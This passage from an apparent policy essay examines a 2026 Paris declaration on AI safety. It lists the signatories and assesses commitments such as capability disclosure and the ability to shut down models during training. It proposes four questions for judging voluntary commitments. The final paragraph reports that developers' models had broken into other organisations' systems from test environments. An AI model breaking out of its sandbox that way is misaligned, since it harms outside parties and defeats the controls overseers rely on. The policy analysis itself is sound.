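International agreements could in principle cover the countries that have no such law. On 9 November 2026, several governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). The list was still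 growing, and an earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has only six of these governments but also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalties, so it is not legally binding. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. But they commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and consistent with their existing arrangements. They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but promise nothing specific about it.

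The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could matter more if those countries adopt strong standards, because the developers have already promised to follow them. But a government that adopts a binding standard doesn't need the promise, and the two countries with the most advanced developers haven't signed.

### Four questions for any proposed commitment

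The record of internet security suggests four things to ask about a safety commitment. None of them settles the matter alone.

1. **Who gains?** If the developer gains even when its rivals do nothing, it will probably adopt the practice in time. If the public gains and the developer falls behind, expect it to weaken the promise.
2. **Who can check?** If anyone can, as with a published framework, publicity may be enough. If only an insider can, the commitment needs an auditor or inspector with a right of access.
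3. **Who can refuse?** Look for a customer, supplier or government that can turn away a developer without the practice, and that wouldn't lose too much by doing so.
4. **How soon could harm come if adoption takes a decade?** The share of routes with a signed record took twelve years to pass half.

The last question can outweigh the others. Suppose a practice would remove a 3% yearly chance of a serious accident. If voluntary adoption rises steadily from nothing to complete over ten years, and the risk falls in proportion, the chance of at least one accident over the decade is about 14%. A law that takes two years to pass and then achieves full compliance would cut that chance to about 6%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chances over the decade would be about 0.5% and 0.2%, and waiting may be wiser than risking a poor rule.

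In the Paris declaration, governments and developers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This promise can reasonably stay voluntary because it places little burden on a developer, anyone can see whether the developer has kept it, and a slow start would do limited damage. The declaration also includes a promise to be able to shut down a model during training and internal use. That promise mainly protects people outside the company, but outsiders can't test it and no customer is likely to insist on it. It needs inspections and penalties now, because developers' models had already broken into other organisations' systems from test environments by the time the companies signed.
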